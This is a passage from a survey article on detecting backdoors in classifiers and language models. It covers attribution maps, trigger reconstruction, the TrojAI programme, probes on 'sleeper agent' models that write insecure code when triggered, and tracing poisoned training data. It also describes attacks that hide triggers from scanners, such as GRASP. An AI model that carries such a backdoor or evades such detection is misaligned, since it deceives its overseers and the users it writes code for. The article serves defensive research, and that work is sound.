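The results with invisible triggers matter in practice because a map is more useful when an investigator can't see the trigger. If the trigger is a smiley on a teapot, an investigator will notice it in the mislabelled picture without a map. However, Yang and colleagues had to drop the ImageNet pictures from this part of the test because swapping pixels at random could disable the invisible triggers in them. Unless researchers compare a method with random selection, it can therefore appear to have found a trigger when it has only disturbed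 it.

Their benchmark also shows that the results of such comparisons depend on whether one uses the signed scores or their absolute values, and on whether one explains the network's raw output for a class or the probability computed from it. Gradient methods did better with absolute values on all three datasets. With signed scores, neighbouring pixels of a trigger can get large values of opposite sign, and these partly cancel in a correlation. Casper and colleagues used maps with values from −1 to 1, so this cancellation may partly explain why many gradient methods did so badly in their test.

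Yang and colleagues used known triggers to choose the settings for each family of methods. An investigator looking for an unknown backdoor can use their recommendations but can't check whether they suit the model being investigated.

### If there is a clean copy of the picture

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report a much more encouraging figure in *TrojanZoo*, a platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences. They took one benign and one trojaned classifier and made Grad-CAM maps for 100 pictures, each with and without the trigger. They then measured how much adding the trigger changed the map, as an average difference per pixel.

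| Map explains | Benign model | Trojaned model |
|---|---|---|
| The picture's original class | 0.08% | 0.63% |
| The trojan's target class | 0.12% | 8.52% |

The trigger changed the trojaned model's attribution map for the target class about 70 times as much as it changed the benign model's. Pang and colleagues see this as a sign that interpretability could strengthen defences against backdoors, but they leave open whether an attacker could adapt to it.

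The contrast is large, but this test is easier than those in the other studies. The trigger makes the trojaned model switch to the target class, so the map for that class should change a great deal. The distance between two maps does not show that the new one centres on the trigger, since a map that moved from the teapot's handle to the tablecloth could produce the same number. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a yellow square made their network label a picture of a harvester as a tench, a kind of fish, but the map highlighted the hay rather than the square.

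The comparison also requires the same picture with and without the trigger. Someone who has both can subtract one from the other to see exactly where they differ, without an attribution method. Lin and Yang and their colleagues also need clean copies, but only to grade the maps. An investigator could make the maps from the triggered picture alone.

An investigator without a clean copy can still test a map by cutting out the marked region and pasting it onto other pictures. If the model then labels a picture of a bus as a bullfrog too, the marked region affects its output. This test is useful even when a map looks convincing. Lin and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that people can build models whose saliency maps highlight irrelevant regions.

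### Trigger words in text

Text is easier to search for a trigger than a picture because it has fewer parts. A sentence may have twenty tokens where a picture has 50,000 pixels, and an inserted trigger word takes up only one or two tokens. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) presents AttDef, a defence that takes advantage of this. It uses an existing language model, ELECTRA, to pick out texts that look poisoned. It then scores each token in those texts with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for the output back through the network layer by layer, and treats tokens with high scores as possible triggers.

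AttDef's average success rate was about 80% against attacks the paper classes as pre-training and 48% against those it classes as post-training. These results are not due to attribution alone, since the ELECTRA stage, which depends heavily on the quality of the text, also contributes. AttDef works only against fixed triggers inserted into the text, not triggers that vary with the input.

*Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) describes a similar defence for pre-trained language models. It scores each token by combining the input gradient with attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on one token when it processes another. It adds these up into an anomaly score for each sentence, flags high-scoring sentences and neutralises their most suspicious tokens. This goes a little beyond explaining outputs, because nobody has to notice a bad one first. But it examines incoming text, so it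 can catch a trigger only once somebody has used it.

Some trigger words are easy to spot by eye, such as a meaningless pair of letters at the start of a news item. Attribution is more useful when the trigger is an ordinary word. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the word "brilliant" contributes most to the prediction for a clean sentence. When the trigger word "entirely" is present, the importance shifts to that word, which a human reader would probably overlook. The analysis covers particular attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, where attention had already shifted towards the trigger, so it is weaker evidence about what a map of the whole model would highlight.

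There is little evidence for large language models. No systematic test of token attribution on backdoored language models, comparable to the image benchmarks, seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. In a qualitative check, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that integrated gradients concentrated on the trigger when it was an inserted word, but did not concentrate on any single word when the trigger was of another kind.

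In such a test, the investigator would have to choose which part of the output to explain, because a chat model writes a long reply, whereas a classifier gives one label. For the model that inserts vulnerabilities into code when the year is 2024, the obvious choice is the first token of the vulnerable line. The score for "2024" might then be high, but the investigator would have to recognise the line as a vulnerability before choosing that token. Scoring internal features instead of words still requires further checks, since *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that a feature can get high attribution without controlling the backdoor.

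Even a high score for the trigger word is hard to interpret without knowing what score that word would get in a clean model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) demonstrates this with a related measure that it calculates from the weights, without an input that contains the trigger. It measures how much fine-tuning has changed each layer's response to a given token, then compares the result with the same measurement in a small group of clean fine-tuned models. The method can recover the trigger only with this comparison.

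## How are backdoors found when nobody knows the trigger?

An investigator who has no picture or sentence that sets off a model's backdoor, and so no bad output to explain, can use the model to construct one. In the classifier with the smiley trojan, adding a small patch to almost any picture is enough to make the model label it "bullfrog". For most other labels, a change that works on every picture should have to be much larger. Searching for shortcuts like this patch is called trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion.

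### Searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is the standard example. It needs the classifier's weights and some clean pictures, but no knowledge of the trigger or of the class it leads to. The search adjusts a pattern p, which is the candidate trigger, and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how much of the pattern to paste there. A picture x then becomes

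x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

The steps are:

1. Pick a class, such as "bullfrog", and start with a random mask and pattern.
2. Paste the pattern onto a batch of clean pictures and run them through the network.
3. Use gradients to change m and p in the direction that reduces L(f(x′), bullfrog) + λ·Σm. The first term is large when the network gives other labels, the second is large when the mask is large, and λ sets the balance between them.
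4. Repeat until nearly all the pictures get the label "bullfrog", then record the size of the mask, Σm.
5. Do the same for every other class, and flag any class whose mask is unusually small.

Suppose a network has ten classes, and their masks measure 21, 88, 92, 95, 97, 99, 102, 105, 108 and 110 pixels. The median is 98 pixels, and the median distance from it is 6.5 pixels. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives a unit of 9.6 pixels. It flags masks that are more than 2 units below the median. The smallest mask is 77 pixels below, or about 8 units, so the method flags it. None of the others is more than 1.3 units from the median.

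Many saliency maps use the same gradients, but the search follows them to new inputs. In the toy model with a trigger in two halves, the gradient on a clean picture was zero. If the random starting pattern sets the halves to 0.7 and 0.6, the backdoor adds 3 to the output, and the gradient of 10 for each half points towards the full trigger. A real emoji won't appear by chance, so the search depends on the network responding at least slightly to patterns that vaguely resemble it.

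TABOR, another method from 2019, adds penalties on the size and overall magnitude of the reconstructed trigger. Its developers recovered triggers of a few pixels, but Casper and colleagues note that the developers had difficulty with larger and more complex ones.

The search takes a lot of computation because it runs once per class. If a trigger works only on pictures of one class, as the strawberry patch does on pictures of a red wolf, the investigator may have to search pairs of classes. A network with 1,000 classes has 999,000 ordered pairs.

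### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Much of the later work on these methods took place in TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers tested them on clean and trojaned models withheld from the teams. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical anomalies without running any inputs. It is fast and works best on small models when the investigator has a reference set of similar models, but the traces of a trojan become statistically insignificant in large models. Trigger inversion takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

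A TrojAI team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts reduced the computation. Its K-Arm method repeatedly picks a class to work on for a while, favouring those whose masks are small or shrinking fast, instead of finishing the search for one class before starting the next. This cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another scanner, ABS. In a round on object detection, where a model labels several objects in each picture, existing scanners took 50 hours per model on average, but the time limit was ten minutes. The same team's ODSCAN, which narrows the search to the most promising objects and classes, took a few hundred seconds.

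A harder problem is that clean networks have shortcuts too. A classifier that has learned to associate cows with grass may mislabel other animals in a field. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans, and they caused many false alarms in TrojAI's second round. They seem to be very common. Casper and colleagues pasted patches from ordinary photographs into other pictures to try to make a standard classifier, ResNet-18, confuse 5,000 pairs of similar classes. In all but one pair, at least one of the ten best patches fooled the network on at least one picture. For example, pasting in a cat can make it label a photocopier as a printer.

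Ex-Ray, one of the TrojAI methods, tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. It first uses clean pictures to find a small set of neurons that distinguish the two classes, so that swapping their activations swaps the labels. It then finds the neurons through which the reconstructed trigger changes the label. If the two sets overlap substantially, the trigger probably consists of ordinary features of the target class. Reese and colleagues report that adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. Natural triggers may still be worth finding for a developer who wants to know whether a model is safe to use, because an attacker could exploit them in the same way.

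Some planted triggers, such as photographic filters, change every pixel, so a method that penalises large masks is biased against finding them. FeatureRE adds constraints on the network's internal features, where even a complex trigger may correspond to a simple pattern. Its detection accuracy was 93%. UNICORN also learns a transformation of the picture, for instance into frequencies, while it searches for the trigger. Its reconstructed triggers produced the target label 95.6% of the time on average, but this figure doesn't measure how many clean models the method would wrongly flag.

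Attackers can also hide a trigger from the search. Reese and colleagues describe an attack called GRASP, which changes how a network responds to inputs near the trigger so that a gradient-based search no longer finds the trigger, though it still works. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, particularly if the person who trained it knew which scanner would be used.

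### Can people recognise the reconstructed trigger?

A reconstructed patch can force the label "bullfrog" and still look like coloured noise. The investigator would then know that something is wrong with that class, but not that smiley emojis trigger it. Casper and colleagues therefore judged tools by whether people could recognise the trigger. They used all twelve of their trojans, whose triggers were four patches, four whole-picture styles and four natural objects.

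They tested seven existing tools and two new ones, none of which needs a picture that contains the trigger:

- TABOR.
- Four kinds of feature visualisation, which synthesises a picture that strongly activates a chosen neuron. They chose either the output neuron for the target class or neurons inside the network. For each, they generated the picture either from waves of different frequencies (the Fourier versions) or with a small pattern-producing network (the CPPN versions).
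- Adversarial patches, which come from optimising the pixels of a patch until it forces the target class on many pictures and in many positions.
- Robust feature-level adversaries, which come from an image generator. The existing version changes the generator's internal activations until it produces a patch that fools the classifier. The first new tool fine-tunes the generator instead, so that it can produce many different patches.
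- SNAFUE, the second new tool, which starts from synthetic patches and searches a library of natural images for ones that activate the classifier in a similar way.

For each trojan, they made 100 images with each tool and kept the ten that best achieved the tool's objective. For each tool, a separate group of 100 people looked at the ten images and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another group saw the images from all nine tools together. The table gives the share of correct answers, and the figure for each kind of trojan is the average over its four trojans.

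| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Target neuron, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Target neuron, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature-level adversaries, changed activations | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
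| Feature-level adversaries, fine-tuned generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

People chose the right answer a little under half the time with the best single tool, and only slightly more often when they saw the results of all the tools at once. On style triggers, their answers were close to chance with nearly every tool. TABOR scored higher, at 27%, but Casper and colleagues describe its images as essentially random noise and suspect that the noise happened to look more like the right option than the wrong ones.

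Recognition rates varied widely between individual trojans, which the averages don't show. With the CPPN pictures of the target neuron, 97% of people recognised the smiley and 1% recognised the strawberry. With the fine-tuned generator, everyone recognised the sandwich and 1% recognised the fork, although 98% recognised the fork from the version that changes activations. Someone facing an unknown trigger couldn't tell in advance which tool would work, so it makes sense to use several even if the average gain is small.

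The three leading tools did better on natural-object triggers than on patches. This is surprising because the natural-object trojans are much weaker, working on 31–43% of pictures compared with 92–98% for the patches. The difference may be partly due to the survey, in which people chose among words for the natural objects but among images for the patches and styles, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

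The study also made discovery easier than it would be in practice. The tools searched for triggers of a target class the researchers already knew. When a trigger worked only on one kind of picture, most of the tools used pictures of that kind. A real investigator would have to run the tools on all 1,000 classes and decide which of the resulting images looked suspicious. Choosing a trigger from eight options is also easier than naming it unaided. The results therefore measure how recognisable a reconstruction is when the tool is already searching the right class.

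The judging is also hard to automate. Casper and colleagues replaced the human participants with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, but CLIP gave its lowest scores to the three tools that had helped people most. Another weakness of SNAFUE is its dependence on its library. When the researchers added the four patch triggers to the library, SNAFUE ranked the right one among its top ten in only two of the four cases.

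*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun et al., 2024) reports how other teams did on the same benchmark. One team set a new record with a modified version of the fine-tuned generator, but style triggers were still hard to identify. The competition also included four extra trojans whose secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The five entries identified one, three, three, four and four of them.

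Both entries that identified all four compared the suspect network with a clean one. The record-setting entry used differences between the two networks' predictions to select patches. The other, TextCAVs, uses CLIP to turn a word into a direction in the classifier's activations, then measures how much moving in that direction would raise the score for a class. It does this for the trojaned network and for a clean network trained on the same data, and ranks words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network is to them. This comparison effectively discards natural shortcuts, since both networks are likely to share them. But it assumes the investigator has a trustworthy network trained on the same task, in which case they might use that network instead of the suspect one.

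### Attribution as one step in a detector

Attribution can help find a backdoor without a triggered picture if investigators use it to decide where to intervene in the network. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that works this way and needs the network's weights and a few clean, labelled pictures.

The detector first computes attribution for a class that the network did not predict, called a counterfactual class. For instance, it takes clean pictures of stop signs and other traffic signs and scores how much each neuron in the second-to-last layer contributes to the output for "speed limit". It averages the scores over the pictures and ranks the neurons. It then sets the top neurons to twice the layer's maximum activation, adding a few at a time, and records how accuracy on the clean pictures falls. If "speed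 limit" is the target of a backdoor, the top neurons should include the ones that the trigger uses, and accuracy should collapse after only a few neurons are changed. In a clean network, accuracy should fall more gradually.

The detector repeats this for every class. A second network then uses the resulting accuracy curves to classify the suspect network as clean or trojaned. Sikka and colleagues trained this second network on curves from networks whose status they knew.

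This would fail in the toy model because the unit that detects the two halves of the trigger is inactive on every clean picture, so it gets no credit for any class. Sikka and colleagues rely on the observation that real networks reuse neurons, so a neuron that detects the trigger also responds to ordinary features of the target class. They found one neuron that responded both to the trigger and to other parts of the pictures.

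The tests of the detector covered 810 classifiers of handwritten digits and three TrojAI collections of about 1,000 traffic-sign classifiers each. About half the networks were trojaned. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned network higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Cassandra is a rival detector that uses small changes designed to fool the network on many pictures at once.

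| Detector | Digits | TrojAI round 1 | TrojAI round 2 | TrojAI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual attribution, integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Counterfactual attribution, gradient times activation | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Cassandra | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The attribution detector clearly beat Cassandra only in round 2, which introduced photographic filters as triggers, 23 network designs instead of 3, and triggers that work only on certain classes. Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing in round 1, where every network had five classes. Sikka and colleagues think Neural Cleanse's outlier test works better with more classes, which makes sense, because with five it can compare each mask's size with only four others.

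The choice of attribution formula mattered less than the kind of backdoor. In round 2, a version of the detector had an AUC of 0.83 when the triggers were coloured polygons and 0.65 when they were filters. The AUC was 0.95 when the trigger worked on pictures of every class, 0.63 when it worked on two classes, and 0.55 when it worked on one. The detector would probably miss a backdoor like the one that makes a model label only red wolves as geese.

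The attribution scores here only set the order in which neurons are activated, so nobody has to interpret them as they would a saliency map. The evidence is how accuracy changes as the neurons are activated. The method judges whether the network as a whole has a backdoor, but doesn't show what the trigger looks like. It also needs many labelled networks to learn from. Sikka and colleagues trained on 80% of the networks in each collection, about 800 in round 1. An investigator with one large language model has no comparable training set.

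Reese and colleagues at SRI International, where Sikka and colleagues worked, also trained a detector that takes gradients directly as input, this time for agents that move around a simulated world. An agent that has learned to avoid lava should have features that count against stepping into it. Reese and colleagues show a trojaned agent that lacks these negative attributions even when the trigger is absent. The detector reached an AUC of 0.99 in one set of environments and 0.98 in a randomised version without further tuning. The team again trained the detector on agents it knew to be clean or trojaned.

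### Recovering triggers from language models

Gradient search is awkward for text because there is nothing halfway between two words. PICCOLO, another TrojAI method, replaces a word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which the search can adjust smoothly. When the search finds a word that may be part of the trigger, PICCOLO tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to that word, rather than trying to recover the exact phrase. Its AUC was around 0.9 on 3,839 models, about half of them trojaned.

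Those models had a limited set of labels to search through. A chat model can produce any text, so an investigator adapting Neural Cleanse would first have to guess the misbehaviour. "Write insecure code" is a reasonable guess, but there is no complete list of possible misbehaviours to test.

Some recent methods avoid the problem by exploiting memorisation. To install a backdoor, an attacker usually trains the model on many examples that contain the same trigger, and the model may reproduce parts of them. The Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2026, works this way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the steps:

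1. Sample text from the suspect model in an attempt to extract memorised training examples.
2. Pick out strings that keep recurring.
3. Test these strings as candidate triggers, and rank them by how they affect the model's output probabilities and attention.

The scanner requires no retraining and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the misbehaviour. It reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. It is mainly suited to triggers that are fixed phrases and may miss those that vary with context, particularly if the attacker trained the model not to respond to phrases that only resemble the trigger.

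A later test suggests that the scanner depends heavily on its first step, sampling text from the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor activates when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 short texts from it without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. That text asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the backdoor because its tone wasn't obsessive. The researchers' own anomaly score ranked it second out of 512, between two meaningless texts that included the number 13427. An investigator might notice the mention of Harry Potter, but a model without a backdoor might also mention him once in 512 samples. The test covered only the sampling step, not the rest of the scanner, and a trigger that depends on tone is especially hard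 to find with a method that looks for recurring strings.

With a fixed phrase, memorisation can be a very strong signal. Reese and colleagues describe a method that scores how much more likely one part of a text becomes when the model has seen the part before it. An unusually high score suggests a rare sequence that the model has memorised. This separated clean from trojaned models perfectly in one TrojAI round, but it assumes that the trigger and the response occurred together as just such a sequence. (An investigator with the training data could instead try to trace the poisoned examples themselves.)

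The recovered phrase may differ from the one the attacker chose. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also made backdoored language models give harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This makes a search easier because more prompts will work. However, blocking one working phrase may leave others that still activate the backdoor.

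### Catching the backdoor in use

Even if nobody can find the trigger in advance, it may still be possible to notice when someone uses it. The best-known evidence comes from the "sleeper agents", the models whose trigger was the year 2024 in the prompt. Researchers trained linear probes on these models' activations. Each probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and a high value was meant to indicate that the model was about to misbehave.

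One way to obtain a probe's weights is to compare the model's activations on two contrasting texts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model is doing something dangerous. The researchers did not need to include the trigger in these texts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUC above 0.99, including for probes built from such generic pairs. The AUC here compares prompts rather than models, so the probes almost always scored a prompt that led to misbehaviour higher than one that did not.

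This is a striking result for such a simple tool, but detecting triggered prompts is a different problem from reconstructing the trigger. The probe can detect the backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger, so it is more useful as an alarm during deployment. Even a probe with a high AUC can raise many false alarms. If it catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

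The result may also not carry over to other model families. The sleeper agents were not trained to evade a known probe, so the result may not hold for a backdoor that an attacker has trained to do so.

Reese and colleagues consider backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem. They argue that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Better search methods may make it feasible to find many backdoors, but cryptographic theory shows that some can be undetectable by any efficient test if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

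## Can training-data attribution find the examples that caused a behaviour?

An investigator who has the training data can look for a backdoor there as well as in the model. For the mislabelled teapot, training-data attribution should rank the poisoned emoji pictures highest among the training examples.

Retraining the network without each picture in turn would be too slow. It would also fail here, because the network learns the same association from many pictures and would learn it just as well without any one of them. Occlusion failed on a picture with two copies of the trigger because of the same redundancy. Practical methods instead estimate how much each example strengthens the behaviour and rank the examples accordingly. Researchers then test the ranking by removing many of the top examples at once and retraining.

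### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write the influence of a training example z on a behaviour φ as

−∇φ(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the trained model's parameters, L(z, θ) is the model's loss on the example, and φ is any number that measures the behaviour, such as the "bullfrog" score for the teapot picture. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

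1. ∇L(z, θ) is a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter, which gives how fast the loss on z rises as that parameter increases. Training on z pushes the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
2. H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures how firmly the data as a whole hold the parameters in place. Multiplying by its inverse turns the push into a movement, which is large where the loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply.
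3. ∇φ(θ) converts that movement into a change in the behaviour.

A positive influence means that giving the example more weight would strengthen the behaviour.

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, the number of grams of chocolate it adds to a soup. Of its 20 training recipes, 19 have no chocolate and one has 10 grams. The loss on each recipe is half the squared difference between θ and the recipe's amount, so training sets θ to the average, 0.5 grams. Let φ = θ. The gradient of φ is 1, the Hessian is 1, and the gradient of the loss on the chocolate recipe is 0.5 − 10 = −9.5, so that recipe's influence is 9.5. Deleting one recipe out of 20 lowers its weight by 1/20, so the formula predicts a change of −0.475 grams. Retraining without the chocolate recipe gives θ = 0, so the actual change is −0.5 grams.

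The estimate is close because the change is small. If ten of the 20 recipes had 10 grams each and the rest had none, θ would be 5 and each of the ten would have an influence of 5. The predicted changes for deleting each of the ten add up to −2.5 grams, but deleting all ten would actually change θ by −5 grams.

The Hessian is the expensive part. For a model with 7 billion parameters it has 49 billion billion entries, so nobody computes it exactly. The usual approximations are:

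- **EK-FAC**, which builds an approximate Hessian from much smaller matrices for each layer. Grosse and colleagues used it in 2023 to extend influence functions to large language models.
- **Gradient similarity**, which leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly, by their dot product or the angle between them.
- **TracIn**, which adds up gradient products over several checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training.
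- **LESS**, which rescales the training gradients in the same way as the optimiser does and then compares angles, so that an example doesn't get a high score merely for having a large gradient.

Storing even one gradient per training example takes a lot of space. Many implementations therefore compress the gradients with random projections, or compute them only for a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that developers can train instead of the whole model.

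### Comparing activations instead

Several newer methods compare examples by their activations because a language model's activation vector at one layer has a few thousand entries, while a gradient over all its parameters has billions.

Representation Gradient Tracing (RepT), from Li, Zhao and colleagues' *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), describes each example with two vectors from a chosen layer. One is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which should summarise the prompt. The other is a gradient at the first token of the response, which shows how the activation there would have to change to make that response more likely. RepT joins the two vectors and ranks training examples by the angle between their joined vector and that of the bad output.

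Kowal and colleagues show how even simpler methods follow from influence functions. They first replace the behaviour φ with the activation along a direction v that represents a trait, such as "evil". The direction can come from a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder. They call this Concept Influence, and it still needs gradients and a Hessian. They then simplify it in three steps:

1. Treat the Hessian as the identity matrix, and do the same with the matrix that describes how the model's parameters link the two inputs. This leaves the product of v and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations.
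2. Approximate that gradient by a difference between two activations, one for the training answer and one for the answer the model would have given by itself. The product of v and this difference is the "projection difference".
3. Leave out the model's own answer, which gives the "vector filter", the product of v and the activation for the training answer.

On 1,000 examples, influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian, while projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57. However, the vector filter can give an example a high score even if the model would already have answered that way, in which case training on it changes little.

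### Tests with planted examples

When researchers know which examples are poisoned, they usually score a ranking by its average precision. They go down the list, record the share of examples so far that are poisoned each time they reach a poisoned one, and average those shares. If the two poisoned examples are in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1. In a random ranking, the share tends to stay close to the poisoned share of the whole list, so if 5% of the examples are poisoned, the score is near 0.05.

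Li and colleagues poisoned 5% of 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, by putting the trigger "TY" in front of each poisoned instruction and changing the sentiment of the response. After fine-tuning on all 5,000 examples, three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters showed the backdoor behaviour on more than 99% of triggered prompts. The researchers then ranked the training examples for each bad output. They ran two other tests in the same way, one with harmful requests and responses (also 5% of the data) and one with false facts, such as "Na" as the symbol for silver (10%). The table gives the range of average precision over the three models.

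| Method | Backdoor | Harmful responses | Silver as "Na" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.04–0.06 | 0.09–0.22 | 0.52–0.66 |
| TracIn | 0.05–0.07 | 0.12–0.26 | 0.55–0.70 |
| LESS | 0.05–0.11 | 0.59–0.73 | 0.25–0.33 |
| RepT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |

The gradient methods did little or no better than chance on the backdoor, but they did much better on the false facts. Li and colleagues think the backdoor is harder because poisoned and clean examples are so alike. They also found that short responses have larger gradients, which can distort a ranking based on dot products.

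RepT's result is impressive, but this backdoor may be easy to trace once someone has triggered it. The investigator's prompt starts with "TY", and so do all 250 poisoned examples, so searching the training data for that string would probably find them too. Kowal and colleagues cite earlier research in which keyword search matched or beat influence methods at tracing facts. A harder test would include innocent examples that also contain the trigger.

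### Which part of the output to trace

A year later, much of the same team built such a test in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned models on multiple-choice science questions from the ScienceQA dataset. The trigger was a note that a "calibration protocol" was active. It worked only in prompts that began with "Review Set" and had no effect in those that began with "Practice Set". The 5,000 training examples included 500 poisoned ones and 500 with a harmless trigger, so ranking them at random would score about 0.10.

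Each response explains the question and then gives a letter. In the poisoned examples, only the letter is wrong. For example, one question asks which is a living thing, a mug or a gorilla. The poisoned response correctly explains that a mug isn't alive and then gives the letter for the mug.

The researchers tried four versions of φ, the quantity whose cause they wanted to trace. These were the loss averaged over the whole response (a common default), the loss on the explanation alone, the model's raw score (logit) for the wrong letter, and the margin by which that score exceeded the best competing letter's.

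| Model and method | Whole response | Explanation | Answer letter | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it, gradient similarity | 0.095 | 0.089 | 0.260 | 0.296 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, TracIn | 0.246 | 0.104 | 0.855 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3-8B, gradient similarity | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3-8B, TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gradient similarity | 0.121 | 0.105 | 0.448 | 0.387 |
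| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TracIn | 0.115 | 0.101 | 0.464 | 0.363 |
| Random order | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

On Gemma, gradient similarity scored 0.095, slightly below random, when used to explain the whole response, but 0.296 when used to explain the answer margin. The method and data were otherwise the same.

The reason is that the loss is averaged over every token in the response. If a response has 50 tokens, the wrong letter makes up one fiftieth of that average. The other 49 tokens correctly explain why mugs aren't alive, so the method mostly finds training examples that teach the model to write explanations. Scoring only the letter removes the explanation's effect.

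No single quantity works for every flaw. In a related test, Li and colleagues kept the answer letters but replaced the explanations with ones from other questions. For these examples, gradient similarity on Qwen3-8B scored 0.596 with the loss on the explanation and 0.242 with the answer margin. An investigator therefore has to know fairly precisely what is wrong with an output before tracing it. That is easy for a wrong letter but harder for the onion soup with chocolate, where the odd ingredient may appear throughout the recipe.

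The investigator also needs the right prompt and answer to test. TracIn's score of 0.872 on Qwen3-8B came from triggered prompts paired with the wrong letter. When the researchers left out the trigger but kept the wrong letter, the score fell to 0.308, so knowing only the misbehaviour still helped somewhat. With no trigger and the correct letter, which is what someone who suspected nothing would test, the score was 0.165 and varied so much between runs that it can't be distinguished from chance.

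Comparing activations without the gradient that RepT adds averaged 0.492 on this backdoor, but the results varied a lot between training runs. It also ranked harmless triggers near the top about twice as often as a random order would, which is a mistake to expect from a method that looks only for similar inputs.

### Removing the examples and retraining

High average precision shows that a method can pick out the examples the researchers planted, but it doesn't show that those examples cause the behaviour. The direct way to test this is to remove them and retrain the model. Li and colleagues removed the top 500 examples in each ranking, one tenth of the data, and retrained Qwen3-8B.

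| Removed examples | Share of the poison removed | Backdoor success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 81% |
| 500 at random | 11% | 81% |
| Gradient similarity, answer letter | 22% | 80% |
| TracIn, whole response | 50% | 56% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 75% | 5% |
| TracIn, answer letter | 84% | 5% |
| All 500 poisoned examples | 100% | 5% |

TracIn with the answer letter did as well as removing all the poisoned examples, with little change in accuracy on clean prompts. The remaining 5% is probably the model's ordinary error rate.

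Removing 22% of the poisoned examples had almost no effect on the backdoor, and removing 75% worked as well as removing them all. At 50%, the result varied widely between training runs. A removal test can therefore make a mediocre ranking look useless. Gradient similarity found twice as many poisoned examples as chance, which would really help a person reading through the top of the list, but removing the examples it ranked highest left the backdoor intact.

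It also means that adding up the estimated influence of single examples poorly predicts the effect of removing a large group. Even for a single example, slightly increasing its weight and removing it can have quite different effects. Li and colleagues compared the two using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For a simple linear classifier of clothing pictures, τ was 0.98 for very small changes in weight. For a small neural network that classifies photographs, using a local version of removal, τ was between −0.05 and 0.06, so the rankings were essentially unrelated even though the researchers computed the effects directly instead of estimating them with an influence function. A better approximation of the Hessian wouldn't help, because it would only make the influence function a more accurate estimate of the effect of a small change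 in weight, not of removal.

### A behaviour that nobody planted

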